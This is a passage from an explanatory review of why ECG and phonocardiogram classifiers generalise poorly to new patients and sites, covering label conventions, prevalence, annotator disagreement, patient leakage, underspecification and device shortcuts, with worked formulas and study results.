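Sinus bradycardia is a rhythm below 60 beats a minute that starts in the heart's normal pacemaker. The models found nearly all the cases labelled "sinus bradycardia" and none of those labelled "bradycardia", which are separate labels in the training collection. "Bradycardia" appears on only 0.32% of the collection's ECGs, or about 280, while thousands of slow rhythms have the more specific label. Training therefore gave the models little basis for predicting the general label for a slow sinus rhythm, but the cardiologist gave it to 39.5% of the footballers. "Bundle branch block", a delay in one of the pathways that carry the electrical signal through the heart's lower chambers, is also a general label alongside more specific ones.

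Goelz and colleagues offer a more physiological explanation. In hospital patients, bradycardia and bundle branch block often accompany disease, so the models may have learned to recognise them only in that context. Their experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a difference in how annotators used the labels. Labelling did affect the results for normal sinus rhythm. Annotators of the training collection used that label only when no other rhythm diagnosis applied, whereas the cardiologist gave it to all 43 footballers. For most of the footballers with slow heart rates, the models predicted sinus bradycardia instead, which was correct under the training convention but counted as a missed case of normal sinus rhythm.

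The scores for footballers with the "bradycardia" and "bundle branch block" labels were nearly all below 0.1. For bradycardia, ECG-FM still usually ranked footballers with the label above those without it (AUROC 0.81). A much lower cut-off could therefore have found many of the labelled footballers, although choosing it would have required labelled ECGs from athletes. Goelz and colleagues conclude that changing the cut-off would not recover these cases, which is too strong a claim for ECG-FM.

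The area under the precision–recall curve rose on the footballers even though AUROC fell. The area increased from 0.57 to 0.66 for ECG-FM, from 0.48 to 0.57 for HuBERT-ECG and from 0.52 to 0.72 for ECGFounder. Precision tends to rise when a condition is more common, because more of the flagged people have it. Complete right bundle branch block, for example, affected under 5% of the clinical patients but 47% of the footballers. A random ranking gives an area roughly equal to the prevalence, which averaged 0.27 across the ten diagnoses among the footballers. AUROC measures how often a person with the condition is ranked above a person without it, so prevalence does not affect it directly.

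Labelling conventions are less likely to explain a larger failure in athletes. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy in Athletes* describes how Palermi and colleagues applied hospital-trained models to 1,115 competitive athletes whose diagnoses were based on imaging. For heart muscle disease, AUROC fell from 0.89 in the hospital data to 0.69 in the athletes. Sensitivity and specificity were both 73%, but only 6% of the flagged athletes had the disease.

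### Prevalence and the meaning of a score

That 6% is so low largely because heart muscle disease affected only 2.7% of the athletes. The positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision, depends on sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and prevalence (π):

PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)]

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. Applied to 1,000 people, it would give these results:

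| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The classifier is equally good at recognising diseased and healthy people in every row. Even the excellent aortic stenosis results in Norway included many false alarms, because only about 2% of participants had the disease. Waaler and colleagues report 41 true positives and 102 false positives, which implies a PPV of 29%, although their paper gives 19.1%.

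A network's probability scores also depend on prevalence. Bayes' theorem is simplest here in terms of odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p):

odds of disease given x = [P(x | disease) / P(x | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If only the prevalence changes, the first bracket stays the same. Dividing by the old prior odds and multiplying by the new ones therefore corrects the score:

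new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives an equivalent rule. If a network is trained at 50% prevalence, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. At 5% prevalence, the prior odds are 1/19 instead of 1, so the corrected odds are 9/19 and the corrected score is 0.32. A recording needs an original score of 0.95 to reach 0.5 after correction. The correction does not change the order of the recordings, so it cannot improve AUROC, but it can fix some misplaced cut-offs like those in Kutlu and Çolak's tests.

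*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a system that predicts antibiotic resistance, uses this correction to adapt its scores to a hospital's local resistance rate. The correction depends on two conditions. The original scores must be accurate probabilities at the old prevalence, and diseased and healthy people must each produce the same signals as before. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) argues that the second condition is reasonable when the disease causes the image and neither the equipment nor the way the disease appears has changed. It still recommends testing on data from the new site.

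Neither condition holds for the footballers, so correcting their scores for prevalence would be unreliable. Goelz and colleagues gave rare diagnoses extra weight during fine-tuning, so the scores did not reflect the original prevalence, and the cardiologist probably used the label "bradycardia" for different ECGs from those given it in the training data. The correction might still look like a remedy for the zero sensitivity, because moving from a prevalence of 0.32% to 39.5% multiplies the odds by about 203, which would turn a score of 0.01 into 0.67.

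A clinic may not know its own prevalence. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses how to estimate it from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled cases. The simplest approach uses the share of recordings that the classifier flags, q:

π_new = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, a flagged share of 14% implies a prevalence of 5%. The estimate fails if sensitivity or specificity has changed at the new site. VGG16 flagged 93% of the Brazilian recordings, which would imply a prevalence of 104% if both values were assumed to be 0.9. A clinic can at least tell from an impossible result that more than prevalence has changed. Unequal prevalence also limits methods that train a network to produce matching features for two sources, since a source with more disease should have a different mix of features.

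### What counts as abnormal

Two sites can have the same patients and still report different prevalences because they define disease differently. Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* that CirCor's murmur and outcome labels come from different people using different evidence. One cardiac physiologist assigned the murmur labels by listening to the recordings and looking at the waveforms, without judging whether a murmur was harmless. Other experts assigned the outcome labels using all the clinical notes, including the echocardiogram.

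In the data for the 2022 PhysioNet competition, a physiologist marked a murmur as present in 19.5% of patient visits and unknown in 7.6%, while other experts judged heart function abnormal in 48.2%. At least 21.1% of visits therefore involved abnormal heart function without an audible murmur. A perfect murmur detector would miss at least 44% of the abnormal cases, even if it also flagged every "unknown" visit. The winning entry for murmur detection had an AUROC of 0.884 on that task, but the same team scored only 0.593 on classifying heart function. The winner on that second task reached 0.693.

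Waaler and colleagues' results show how far the score of a single network can move when only the definition of a positive case changes:

| What counted as positive | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A clear murmur (grade 2 or higher) | 0.969 |
| Any stenosis, or at least moderate regurgitation | 0.60 |
| Any stenosis, or severe regurgitation | 0.73 |
| Any stenosis, or at least moderate regurgitation with symptoms | 0.86 |

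The first row gives results for individual recordings, and the other rows use the highest predicted grade from each participant's four recordings. In 45.8% of the clear murmurs, ultrasound showed none of the valve disease listed in the second row, and much of the regurgitation produced no clear murmur. Someone who tested this murmur detector against ultrasound diagnoses from another hospital could easily blame the new stethoscope for a drop in performance caused by the change in labels.

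A label can also be assigned too early to capture a developing disease. Shaulian and colleagues describe a network that detects weak pumping of the left ventricle from an ECG. Patients whom it flagged despite normal pumping on ultrasound were more likely to develop weak pumping later. Some of these false positives may have been early detections, but they count as errors when the label is based on one day's ultrasound.

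### When annotators disagree

Annotators who share a definition still disagree about individual recordings. In the Norwegian study, two general practitioners agreed on whether a murmur was present in 94.2% of recordings. Because most recordings had no murmur, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

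Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published kappa of 0.717 implies that the two doctors would have agreed on about 80% of recordings by chance alone. They had trained together and periodically discussed their disagreements, so annotators at separate hospitals would probably agree less.

In *Interpretation of Heart and Lungs Sounds Acquired via Remote, Digital Auscultation* (Magor, Berkov and colleagues, 2023), seven specialists in internal medicine judged 70 heart recordings through identical headphones. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.469 on whether a murmur was present, 0.304 on whether the recording was normal or pathological, and only 0.199 on technical quality. The labels that researchers use to discard noisy recordings may therefore also be unreliable.

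Disagreement between clinicians can be greatest for the most important diagnoses. *Cardiac Auscultatory Skills of Academic Family Physicians* compared family doctors' findings with a paediatric cardiologist's in 715 children. The cardiologist agreed with 91.4% of the doctors' "normal" findings and 83.7% of their "innocent murmur" findings, but with only 19 of the 54 murmurs the doctors called pathological.

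Label errors can make a perfect network look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and an annotator mislabels 5% of the diseased people and 5% of the healthy ones. The annotator would then label 140 people as diseased, of whom 95 have the disease and 45 are healthy. A perfect network would classify those 45 as healthy, so it would appear to miss 45 of 140 cases.

A network that classified everyone correctly would flag 95 of the 140 people labelled as diseased, so its measured sensitivity would be 68%. At 50% prevalence, the same labelling error rates would give a measured sensitivity of 95%. Measured sensitivity can therefore be lower in a population with less disease, even if the network makes no mistakes.

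Training on many labels can average out an annotator's random errors, but not their consistent habits. One physiologist assigned all of CirCor's murmur labels, so a network trained on them also learns that person's threshold for calling a faint sound a murmur.

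## Why many heartbeats can still be a small sample

Kutlu and Çolak trained on 19,460 five-second segments of CirCor recordings, but these came from only 753 patients, about 26 segments each. Segments from one patient come from the same heart and chest wall and usually have the same diagnosis. Neighbouring segments also overlap by half. Another segment from the same patient therefore adds much less information than one from a new patient.

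### Counting independent cases

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. Suppose a dataset has N segments, with m from each patient, and any two segments from the same patient have correlation r. If single segments have variance σ², the variance of their average is

(σ² / N) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent segments would give σ² / N, so the correlated ones are worth

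N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For the CirCor training set, m is 25.8, and the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation r | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19,460 |
| 0.1 | about 5,590 |
| 0.5 | about 1,450 |
| 0.9 | about 830 |
| 1 | 753 |

With n for the number of patients, the same formula becomes

1 / N_eff = r / n + (1 − r) / N

Longer recordings shrink only the second term. At r = 0.5, recording every patient for twice as long would raise the effective number from about 1,450 to 1,480, while recruiting twice as many patients would raise it to 2,900.

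The formula is exact for an average if every patient contributes equally and every pair of segments has the same correlation. It is only a guide for a network, which uses many features, each with its own correlation. A patient's chest wall filters all of their segments in much the same way, whereas a cough may affect only one. The labels vary least within a patient. If murmurs are as common among the 753 patients as in the whole public portion of CirCor, only about 140 people supplied all the murmur examples.

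Bomatter and Gouk (2025), in *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, give a counterpart for trained models. When people differ substantially from one another, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√n + 1/√(mn)

Here too, more segments per person reduce only the second term. Bomatter and Gouk tested this on recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). They used three datasets of more than 1,000 people each and varied the number of people and the number of segments separately. For detecting abnormal recordings and diagnosing dementia, adding people helped even when the total number of segments stayed the same, while adding segments from the same people barely helped.

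Sleep staging was an exception, since training on 25 people with as many segments as possible matched training on 400 people with five segments each. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) similarly reports that most models gained more from longer recordings on a sleep dataset, but more from extra people on two datasets of clinical abnormalities. This is probably because each sleeper goes through several sleep stages in one night and so supplies examples of several classes, whereas a person with dementia supplies examples of only one. Murmur detection is like the dementia task in this respect.

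### Patient leakage

Patient leakage occurs when recordings from one person appear in both the training and test data. A network can then learn to associate that person's QRS shape with a label, and answer correctly in the test by recognising the person instead of the disease. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) describes this problem in Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, where an extra electrical pathway gives the QRS complex a slurred start called a delta wave. The delta wave's shape is stable and specific to the patient, so two ECGs from one patient can be nearly identical in the part a detector uses.

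The best-known demonstration uses the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has 109,494 labelled beats but only 48 recordings. Many researchers shuffled the beats and split them at random. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) credits de Chazal and colleagues with the stricter alternative, which trains on one group of patients and tests on another. *DeepArrhythmia* compares the two splits for the same convolutional network, by the share of abnormal beats that it detected:

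| Type of beat | Random split of beats | Separate patients |
|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular (an early beat from above the lower chambers) | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Fusion (a normal and a ventricular beat merged) | 87.5% | 0.5% |

Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because the random split also lets the network train on a wider range of patients. The patient-wise score for fusion beats is also a poor estimate. More than 90% of the 803 fusion beats in the database come from two recordings, which makes them close to a sample of two. The standard split puts one of these recordings in each half, so the network learned fusion beats mainly from one person and was tested mainly on another's.

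Heart sound researchers have a harder problem because the PhysioNet/CinC 2016 release has no patient identifiers. Siddiqui and Saha (2025) report in *AudioFuse* that some patients appear on both sides of its official split, and say they removed all such cases from their training data. They appear to mean the split between the public training and validation folders. The copied files in those folders are easy to remove, but it is unclear how anyone could find every other recording from the same people.

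Splitting the recordings in this collection at random almost guarantees leakage, because there are 4.2 recordings per patient on average. If 80% of recordings go into training and a test recording comes from a patient with four recordings, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three is in the training set.

*Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* rebuilt Siddiqui and Saha's network and tested it on data split by recording. The split could not separate patients, so recordings from the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets. The rebuilt network's AUROC was 0.941, compared with Siddiqui and Saha's 0.861. Leakage may account for some of the difference, but the test recordings also differed, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

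Like duplicate recordings, patient leakage makes the drop in performance on a new dataset look larger than it is. Developers who use a leaky test to choose between networks will also tend to favour the one that best memorises patients.

### Six sites are six draws of recording condition

*Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms* (2018) argues that separating patients doesn't remove the problem, because patients within a database resemble each other, as heartbeats within a patient do. Recordings from one site share equipment, filter settings, rooms and staff. If each site is one draw from all the recording conditions a network might be used in, PhysioNet/CinC 2016 contains six draws, despite its 764 patients. It may contain seven, since the Dalian researchers probably used two kinds of stethoscope.

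The effective sample size formula applies here with sites in place of patients. Suppose the collection's 3,240 recordings came equally from six sites, and any two recordings from the same site had a correlation of only 0.1. The effective sample size would be about 59 independent recordings, and adding more patients from those sites could not raise it above 60.

The real collection is less balanced, because Dalian supplies two thirds of it. If w₁ to w₆ are the sites' shares of the recordings, and differences between sites outweigh all other variation, the effective number of sites is

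1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₆²) = 2.1

An average over all the recordings is then about as informative about sites in general as an average over two equally sized sites. Training that counts every recording equally also gives Dalian two-thirds of the weight.

With so few sites, a collection can easily miss a common recording condition. If one clinic in ten used a stethoscope that muted murmurs, six clinics chosen at random would have a 53% chance of including none of those clinics, no matter how many patients each one recruited.

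Variety also makes a dataset harder to learn from. *Quantity versus Diversity* (2024) used 2,993 EEGs from one hospital and 55,787 from 39 hospitals, and suggests that having more recordings may compensate for the diversity. The two collections differ in both size and variety, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributes.

### Overfitting and underspecification

A network overfits when it relies on peculiarities of its training examples, for instance by memorising the noise in the recordings. It then does worse on held-out patients, even those from the same source, so an ordinary test can detect overfitting if no information from the test set has leaked into training.

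*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that such a test cannot detect. Training is underspecified when it could produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. These networks may behave very differently on data from other sources.

A model with two inputs shows how this happens. Let x₁ and x₂ be the loudness of a murmur at 150 and 300 Hz, in decibels, and suppose the two are equal in every training recording. The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any weights that add up to 1 give the same scores, and no test at the original clinic could distinguish between them. Because the inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. Suppose a clinic then buys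 a stethoscope that weakens 300 Hz by 10 dB. The score stays the same if the weights are 1 and 0, falls by 5 if they are both 0.5, and falls by 10 if they are 0 and 1.

Researchers look for this effect by training the same network several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network this way to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies' AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007, allowing for the different numbers of images). They also trained 50 copies of a network that classifies everyday photographs. Those copies had almost identical accuracies on ordinary images, but their accuracies varied more on heavily pixelated ones.

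*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* found a similar pattern with four seeds and a second retinal dataset. On that dataset, the network detected between 16% and 35% of the patients who needed referral, depending only on the seed. The main published run was the best of the four.

ECG results are less consistent. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction*, changing the random seed caused about eight times as much variation on external data as on internal data. In *ECG-LabWAS* (2026), which adapted an ECG foundation model to predict abnormal blood tests, it caused very little variation on either. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds for three of these experiments.

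| Task and measure | Seeds | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, accuracy | 50 | 0.759 ± 0.001 | 0.197 ± 0.024 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease, weighted kappa | 4 | 0.882 ± 0.009 | 0.410 ± 0.057 |
| Blood tests from ECG, AUROC | 3 | 0.615 ± 0.004 | 0.625 ± 0.002 |

The ECG result is reassuring but limited. It comes from only three seeds, and each external score is an average over 47 tasks, so a seed's gains on some tasks could hide its losses on others. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for distribution shift, gives broader evidence that seeds do not always matter more on new data. Across most of its datasets, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 percentage points on new sources and 2.0 on familiar ones. *WILDS* supplies several training sources and a separate unfamiliar source for choosing between models, which may rule out many networks that would fail elsewhere.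 Weight decay, dropout and early stopping also limit which networks training produces, but they do not necessarily favour those that work on a new device.

For heart sounds, the closest evidence comes from Kutlu and Çolak's five copies of PCG-MambaConformer. Any two copies shared three quarters of their training patients, yet their AUROCs on the Yaseen clips differed by up to 0.17. All five classified the same 1,000 clips, so the copies themselves must have differed, through their training patients, the randomness of training or both. Kutlu and Çolak attribute the spread to the small size of the Yaseen set, but that can hardly be the main reason.

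Siddiqui and Saha's network has one branch that analyses the waveform and another that analyses a spectrogram. In the rebuilt version, blanking the spectrogram changed the AUROC by less than 0.001, although the spectrogram branch reached 0.930 when trained alone. When the network started from separately trained branches, it used the spectrogram, but with no demonstrated gain over averaging the two branches' scores. The starting weights therefore largely determined which input the network used, and this was hard to tell from its score on familiar data.

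The choice of input could matter on another dataset. Siddiqui and Saha trained separate networks on spectrograms and waveforms. On PhysioNet/CinC 2016, the spectrogram network scored 0.807 and the waveform network 0.822. They then retrained the final layers on recordings from PASCAL, a small collection recorded through a phone app, but the networks still scored only 0.487 and 0.678 on that dataset.

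### How scores change with more patients

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes with the amount of training data. The largest recent one for ECG is in *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2026), which trained a network on data from between 1,000 and 1,050,000 Brazilian patients and tested it each time on 8,475 other patients from the same telehealth service. The average AUROC over 66 diagnoses rose steeply up to about 15,000 patients and slowly after that. It was 0.951 with 15,000 patients and 0.978 with the full collection of 2.1 million. The area under the precision–recall curve rose more, from 0.410 to 0.561, mainly because the larger collection has more examples of rare diagnoses. Results varied most between repeated runs at the smallest sizes.

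When a dataset has few subjects, adding more still improves accuracy sharply. In *Human Activity Recognition Based on Electrocardiogram Data Only* (2025), accuracy on ten new people rose from 58% to 72% with the last increase in the number of training subjects, to 37.

These tests all used data from the same source as the training data. *TopSeg* gives a learning curve for an unfamiliar dataset. Its developers trained networks to locate the four parts of each heartbeat, using increasing shares of the PhysioNet/CinC 2016 subjects, and tested them on CirCor. The scores are macro F1, as percentages:

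| Share of subjects | Approximate number | Convolutional network on mel spectrograms | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| 10% | 76 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| 25% | 191 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| 50% | 382 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| 100% | 764 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

More patients clearly helped on the new dataset, and the last doubling still added about four points. But the developers drew subjects at random from all six databases, so the larger samples also represented the smaller sites better. A 5% sample would include only one or two of the 31 patients from Thessaloniki. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from more patients and how much from more varied recording conditions. Finding S1 and S2 may also transfer more easily than detecting a faint murmur.

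Plagwitz, Doldi and colleagues (2025), in *QTcNet*, come closer to separating the two. Their network estimates the QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave), corrected for heart rate. They trained it on equal numbers of ECGs from a Boston hospital and a Münster emergency department until they had used all 60,150 from Münster, then added more from Boston alone. The error kept falling on other Boston ECGs, but the average absolute error on three datasets with expert measurements began to rise.

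The cause may be the training labels rather than the recording conditions in Boston. ECG machines' own software produced the labels, so the network may have learned labeling patterns specific to the software used in Boston from the extra data. In either case, adding more patients from one source improved the fit only to that source.

The three expert datasets are also weaker evidence than their sizes suggest. One comes from the Münster hospital that supplied half the training data. Another has 5,219 ECGs from only 22 volunteers. If ECGs from the same volunteer have a correlation of r = 0.5, the dataset is equivalent to about 44 independent cases.

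Some tasks need far fewer patients. *Robust screening of atrial fibrillation with distribution classification* reports stable performance from about 50 to 100 training examples of atrial fibrillation. Training the method on one of three datasets and testing it on another gave AUROCs from 0.924 to 0.982. Training on the same source gave the best result on two of the three test sets, but training on a different dataset worked better on the third.

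## How networks learn the recording source instead of the disease

Sources in a pooled dataset differ in their equipment and in their mix of sick and healthy people, so a network that can tell the sources apart can predict many diagnoses without using any information about the heart. The network is then relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training collection only because of how the data were gathered. Medical imaging has many known examples. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) mentions markers specific to one hospital, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) lists the site where a chest X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner and chest drains visible in the image.

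### A classifier that ignores the heart

The PhysioNet/CinC 2016 collection shows how much a shortcut can be worth. Suppose a classifier recognises which of the six databases a recording came from and always outputs the commoner label there. With the counts from Koike and colleagues, it would do this well:

| Database | Output for every recording | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| training-a (MIT) | Abnormal | 292 | 117 |
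| training-b (Aalborg) | Normal | 386 | 104 |
| training-c (Thessaloniki) | Abnormal | 24 | 7 |
| training-d (Haute Alsace) | Abnormal | 28 | 27 |
| training-e (Dalian) | Normal | 1,958 | 183 |
| training-f (Shiraz) | Normal | 80 | 34 |
| Total | | 2,768 | 472 |

The classifier labels 85.4% of the recordings correctly, compared with 79.5% for labeling every recording normal. It correctly labels 344 of the 665 abnormal recordings (a sensitivity of 51.7%) and 2,424 of the 2,575 normal ones (a specificity of 94.1%), so its balanced accuracy is 72.9%.

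An even simpler rule, which flags every recording not from Dalian, has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a specificity of 76.0%. The example algorithm that Clifford and colleagues gave competitors, which analysed heart sound timing, had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 77% in cross-validation.

The classifier cannot tell diseased recordings from healthy ones in a seventh database. If all the new recordings resemble those from one familiar database, it gives them all that database's label, and balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. VGG16 similarly flagged nearly all the Brazilian recordings, but it is unclear from that experiment whether a shortcut was the cause.

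### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A network that assigns every recording a 20.5% probability of being abnormal, the overall rate, has a cross-entropy of 0.73 bits. If it instead assigns each recording the abnormal rate in its source database, the cross-entropy falls to 0.56 bits. A network can therefore remove 24% of the loss by recognising the database, without learning anything about hearts.

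Using the source also improves predictions on the training data because, by Bayes' theorem, the odds of disease given a sound depend on the odds of disease at its source. Suppose a sound is five times as likely to come from a diseased heart as from a healthy one. At MIT the odds of an abnormal label are 292/117, or 2.5, so the sound raises them to 12.5, a probability of 93%. At Dalian the odds are 183/1,958, or 0.093, and the same sound gives a probability of only 32%. A network must therefore use the source to reach the lowest possible loss on the pooled collection.

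Developers often repeat abnormal recordings during training until there are as many of them as normal ones. This multiplies the odds that a recording is abnormal by the same factor at every source, so the odds at MIT remain 27 times those at Dalian, and the source remains just as useful a shortcut for predicting the label.

The recording source can also be easier to learn than the disease. A stethoscope's frequency response affects every moment of a recording, whereas a murmur may be faint and fill only part of each beat. Humayun and colleagues found that a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no rules, could identify the recording device with 95.1% accuracy in the 2016 collection and another from Shenzhen. Always guessing the most common device would have been right about half the time. In earlier work with the same two collections, the team trained an autoencoder, a network that learns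 to compress and rebuild its input. Its features separated the two collections from each other rather than normal hearts from abnormal ones.

### One sensor for the healthy, another for the sick

In the Dalian database, the sensor is a much stronger shortcut than the low rate of disease. Humayun and colleagues report that the researchers there recorded normal hearts in a laboratory, with either an MLT201 or a piezoelectric sensor, and abnormal hearts in a hospital, with a 3M Littmann stethoscope. If this holds for all 2,141 Dalian recordings in the public release, a classifier that recognised the sensor would get them all right. Combining that classifier with the majority rule for the other five databases would raise accuracy on the whole collection to 91.1% and balanced accuracy to 86.7%. VGG16 was 91.9% accurate on held-out recordings from this collection. A score around 90% on this collection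 is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about heart disease.

Results from Azam and colleagues suggest that networks use this shortcut. The abnormal recordings from both Dalian and Aalborg come from patients with coronary artery disease, which often causes no murmur, but the Aalborg researchers used one model of stethoscope for everyone. Azam and colleagues retrained the convolutional network from the winning 2016 entry and tested it separately on held-out recordings from five of the databases. It was 100% accurate on Dalian and 63.3% on Aalborg. Ten versions of their own network scored between 98.9% and 100% on Dalian and 68.4% to 77.6% on Aalborg.

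They attribute the original network's uneven results to overfitting to the most common stethoscope. The match between sensor and diagnosis better explains a perfect score, because extra training on one device would not make a nearly silent disease so easy to detect. Recording quality may account for part of the gap. Clifford and colleagues marked 24.9% of Aalborg's training recordings as too noisy to judge, compared with 6.2% of Dalian's.

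Giving some Dalian recordings more weight in training cannot remove the link between sensor and disease, because the database has no healthy heart recorded with the Littmann and no diseased heart recorded with the other sensors.

A network cannot benefit from recognising a database that was left out of its training. When Koike and colleagues left out each database in turn, their baseline network had an average balanced accuracy of 56.0%, ranging from 49.3% on Dalian to 64.5% on Thessaloniki. But a low score on an unseen database does not prove that the network had learned a shortcut. The example algorithm of Clifford and colleagues used only the durations of the four parts of the heartbeat, yet its score fell from 0.71 in ordinary cross-validation to an average of 0.59 on unseen databases. These durations carry little information about a stethoscope's frequency response, so differences in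 patients and labels between databases are a likelier cause of the drop.

### Testing whether a network uses the source

To show that a network relies on the source, an experiment has to change the link between source and diagnosis and nothing else. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, describe such an audit for foundation models. It treats a classifier as two parts. The encoder is the pretrained network, which the researchers leave unchanged, and it turns each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The head is a small linear classifier that predicts the diagnosis from the embedding. The audit has four steps:

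1. **Recover.** Train a separate linear classifier to identify the device from the embedding. This measures how much information about the device is available to the head.
2. **Stress.** Fit two heads to the same embeddings. The "exposed" head learns from data in which device and diagnosis are linked, and the "control" head learns from the same data with weights that remove the link. Test both on held-out recordings, first with the link in place and then with it reversed.
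3. **Intervene.** Use the training data to find the component of the embedding that distinguishes the devices. Subtract it from every embedding without changing either head.
4. **Verify.** Check that the subtraction helps more than subtracting random components of the same size, and that it costs no more than a preset amount of ordinary accuracy.

In the second step, the researchers reverse the link by reweighting the recordings instead of collecting new ones. Suppose 40% of the held-out recordings are abnormal ones from device A, and the reversed condition calls for 10%. Each of those recordings then counts a quarter as much. The overall shares of each device and each diagnosis stay the same throughout. The result is the excess vulnerability, G:

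G = [AUROC(linked) − AUROC(reversed)] for the exposed head − [AUROC(linked) − AUROC(reversed)] for the control head

Subtracting the control head's loss removes any effect of the reweighting that is unrelated to learning the link. The method works only if every combination of device and diagnosis occurs in the data, so it could not be used to audit the Dalian sensors.

### An EEG test with a built-in shortcut

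Mussabayeva and colleagues first tested the audit on a case where they knew the right answer. An EEG measures voltages on the scalp relative to a reference, and software can recompute a recording for a different reference. They made three versions of each recording, using the average of the electrodes, an electrode on top of the head, and the two ears as the reference, so the brain activity and the diagnosis were identical across versions.

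They then linked one reference to abnormal recordings in the exposed head's training data. It accompanied 60% of the abnormal recordings and, to keep its overall share at a third, about 7% of the normal ones. Each reference took this role in turn. The table shows average AUROCs on 185 held-out recordings for five encoders that had learned both to classify recordings and to reconstruct them:

| Head | Linked | No link | Reversed |
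|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 |
| Exposed, after subtraction | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

G was 0.225 for these encoders and 0.197 for five others trained only to classify. When the link was present, the exposed head scored 0.062 higher than the control, so a developer comparing the two on ordinary held-out data would have chosen the head with the shortcut.

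For one normal recording, the exposed head's predicted probability of abnormality was 76% with the average reference, but 14% and 19% with the other two. The control head's probabilities ranged only from 32% to 36%. Across all the recordings, changing the reference changed the exposed head's classification in 44.5% of cases and the control head's in 13.8%.

The researchers subtracted a two-dimensional component that they had found without using any diagnoses. This brought G to within 0.003 of zero for every encoder and changed AUROC on ordinary tests by less than 0.002. For the encoders in the table, a newly trained classifier then identified the reference only 36% of the time, down from 92% (chance is 33%). Subtracting random components instead hardly changed G.

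The result shows that the audit can find and remove this kind of shortcut. The case is favourable because having three versions of every recording makes the effect of the reference easy to isolate. The researchers also split the data by recording and do not claim to have separated patients.

### Three verdicts on real ECG devices

PTB-XL has no such paired versions, so the audit had to rely on the devices that hospitals happened to use. Mussabayeva and colleagues took 8,888 ECGs from the two most common devices at one site. Normal ECGs made up 82% of the recordings from one device and 29% of those from the other, an odds ratio of about 11. Device and diagnosis can therefore be strongly linked in a dataset even when all the devices come from one manufacturer.

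The study audited ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, a single-lead encoder. It also tested ECGFounder on two devices at another site, where the link was almost absent. G had to be at least 0.01 to count as reliance, and the subtraction was allowed to lower AUROC by at most 0.01, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| Encoder and devices | G | G after subtraction | Change in ordinary AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
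| ECGFounder, strong link | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Reliance; subtraction accepted |
| ECGFounder, weak link | 0.00007 | not tested | not tested | No reliance |
| CLEF-Small, strong link | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Reliance; subtraction rejected |

For ECGFounder, subtracting one direction from the embedding removed 91% of the excess vulnerability, G. Before the subtraction, the exposed head's AUROC fell from 0.943 with the link between source and disease in place to 0.878 with it reversed. After the subtraction, it stayed between 0.911 and 0.913. The control head's AUROC had also fallen before the subtraction, from 0.936 to 0.895, so without a control, the loss attributed to the shortcut would have been nearly three times G.

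With CLEF-Small, the same procedure removed information about disease along with information about the device. After the subtraction, both heads did worse with the original link than with the reversed one. Adversarial domain adaptation, which Kutlu and Çolak tried on heart sounds, carries a similar risk.

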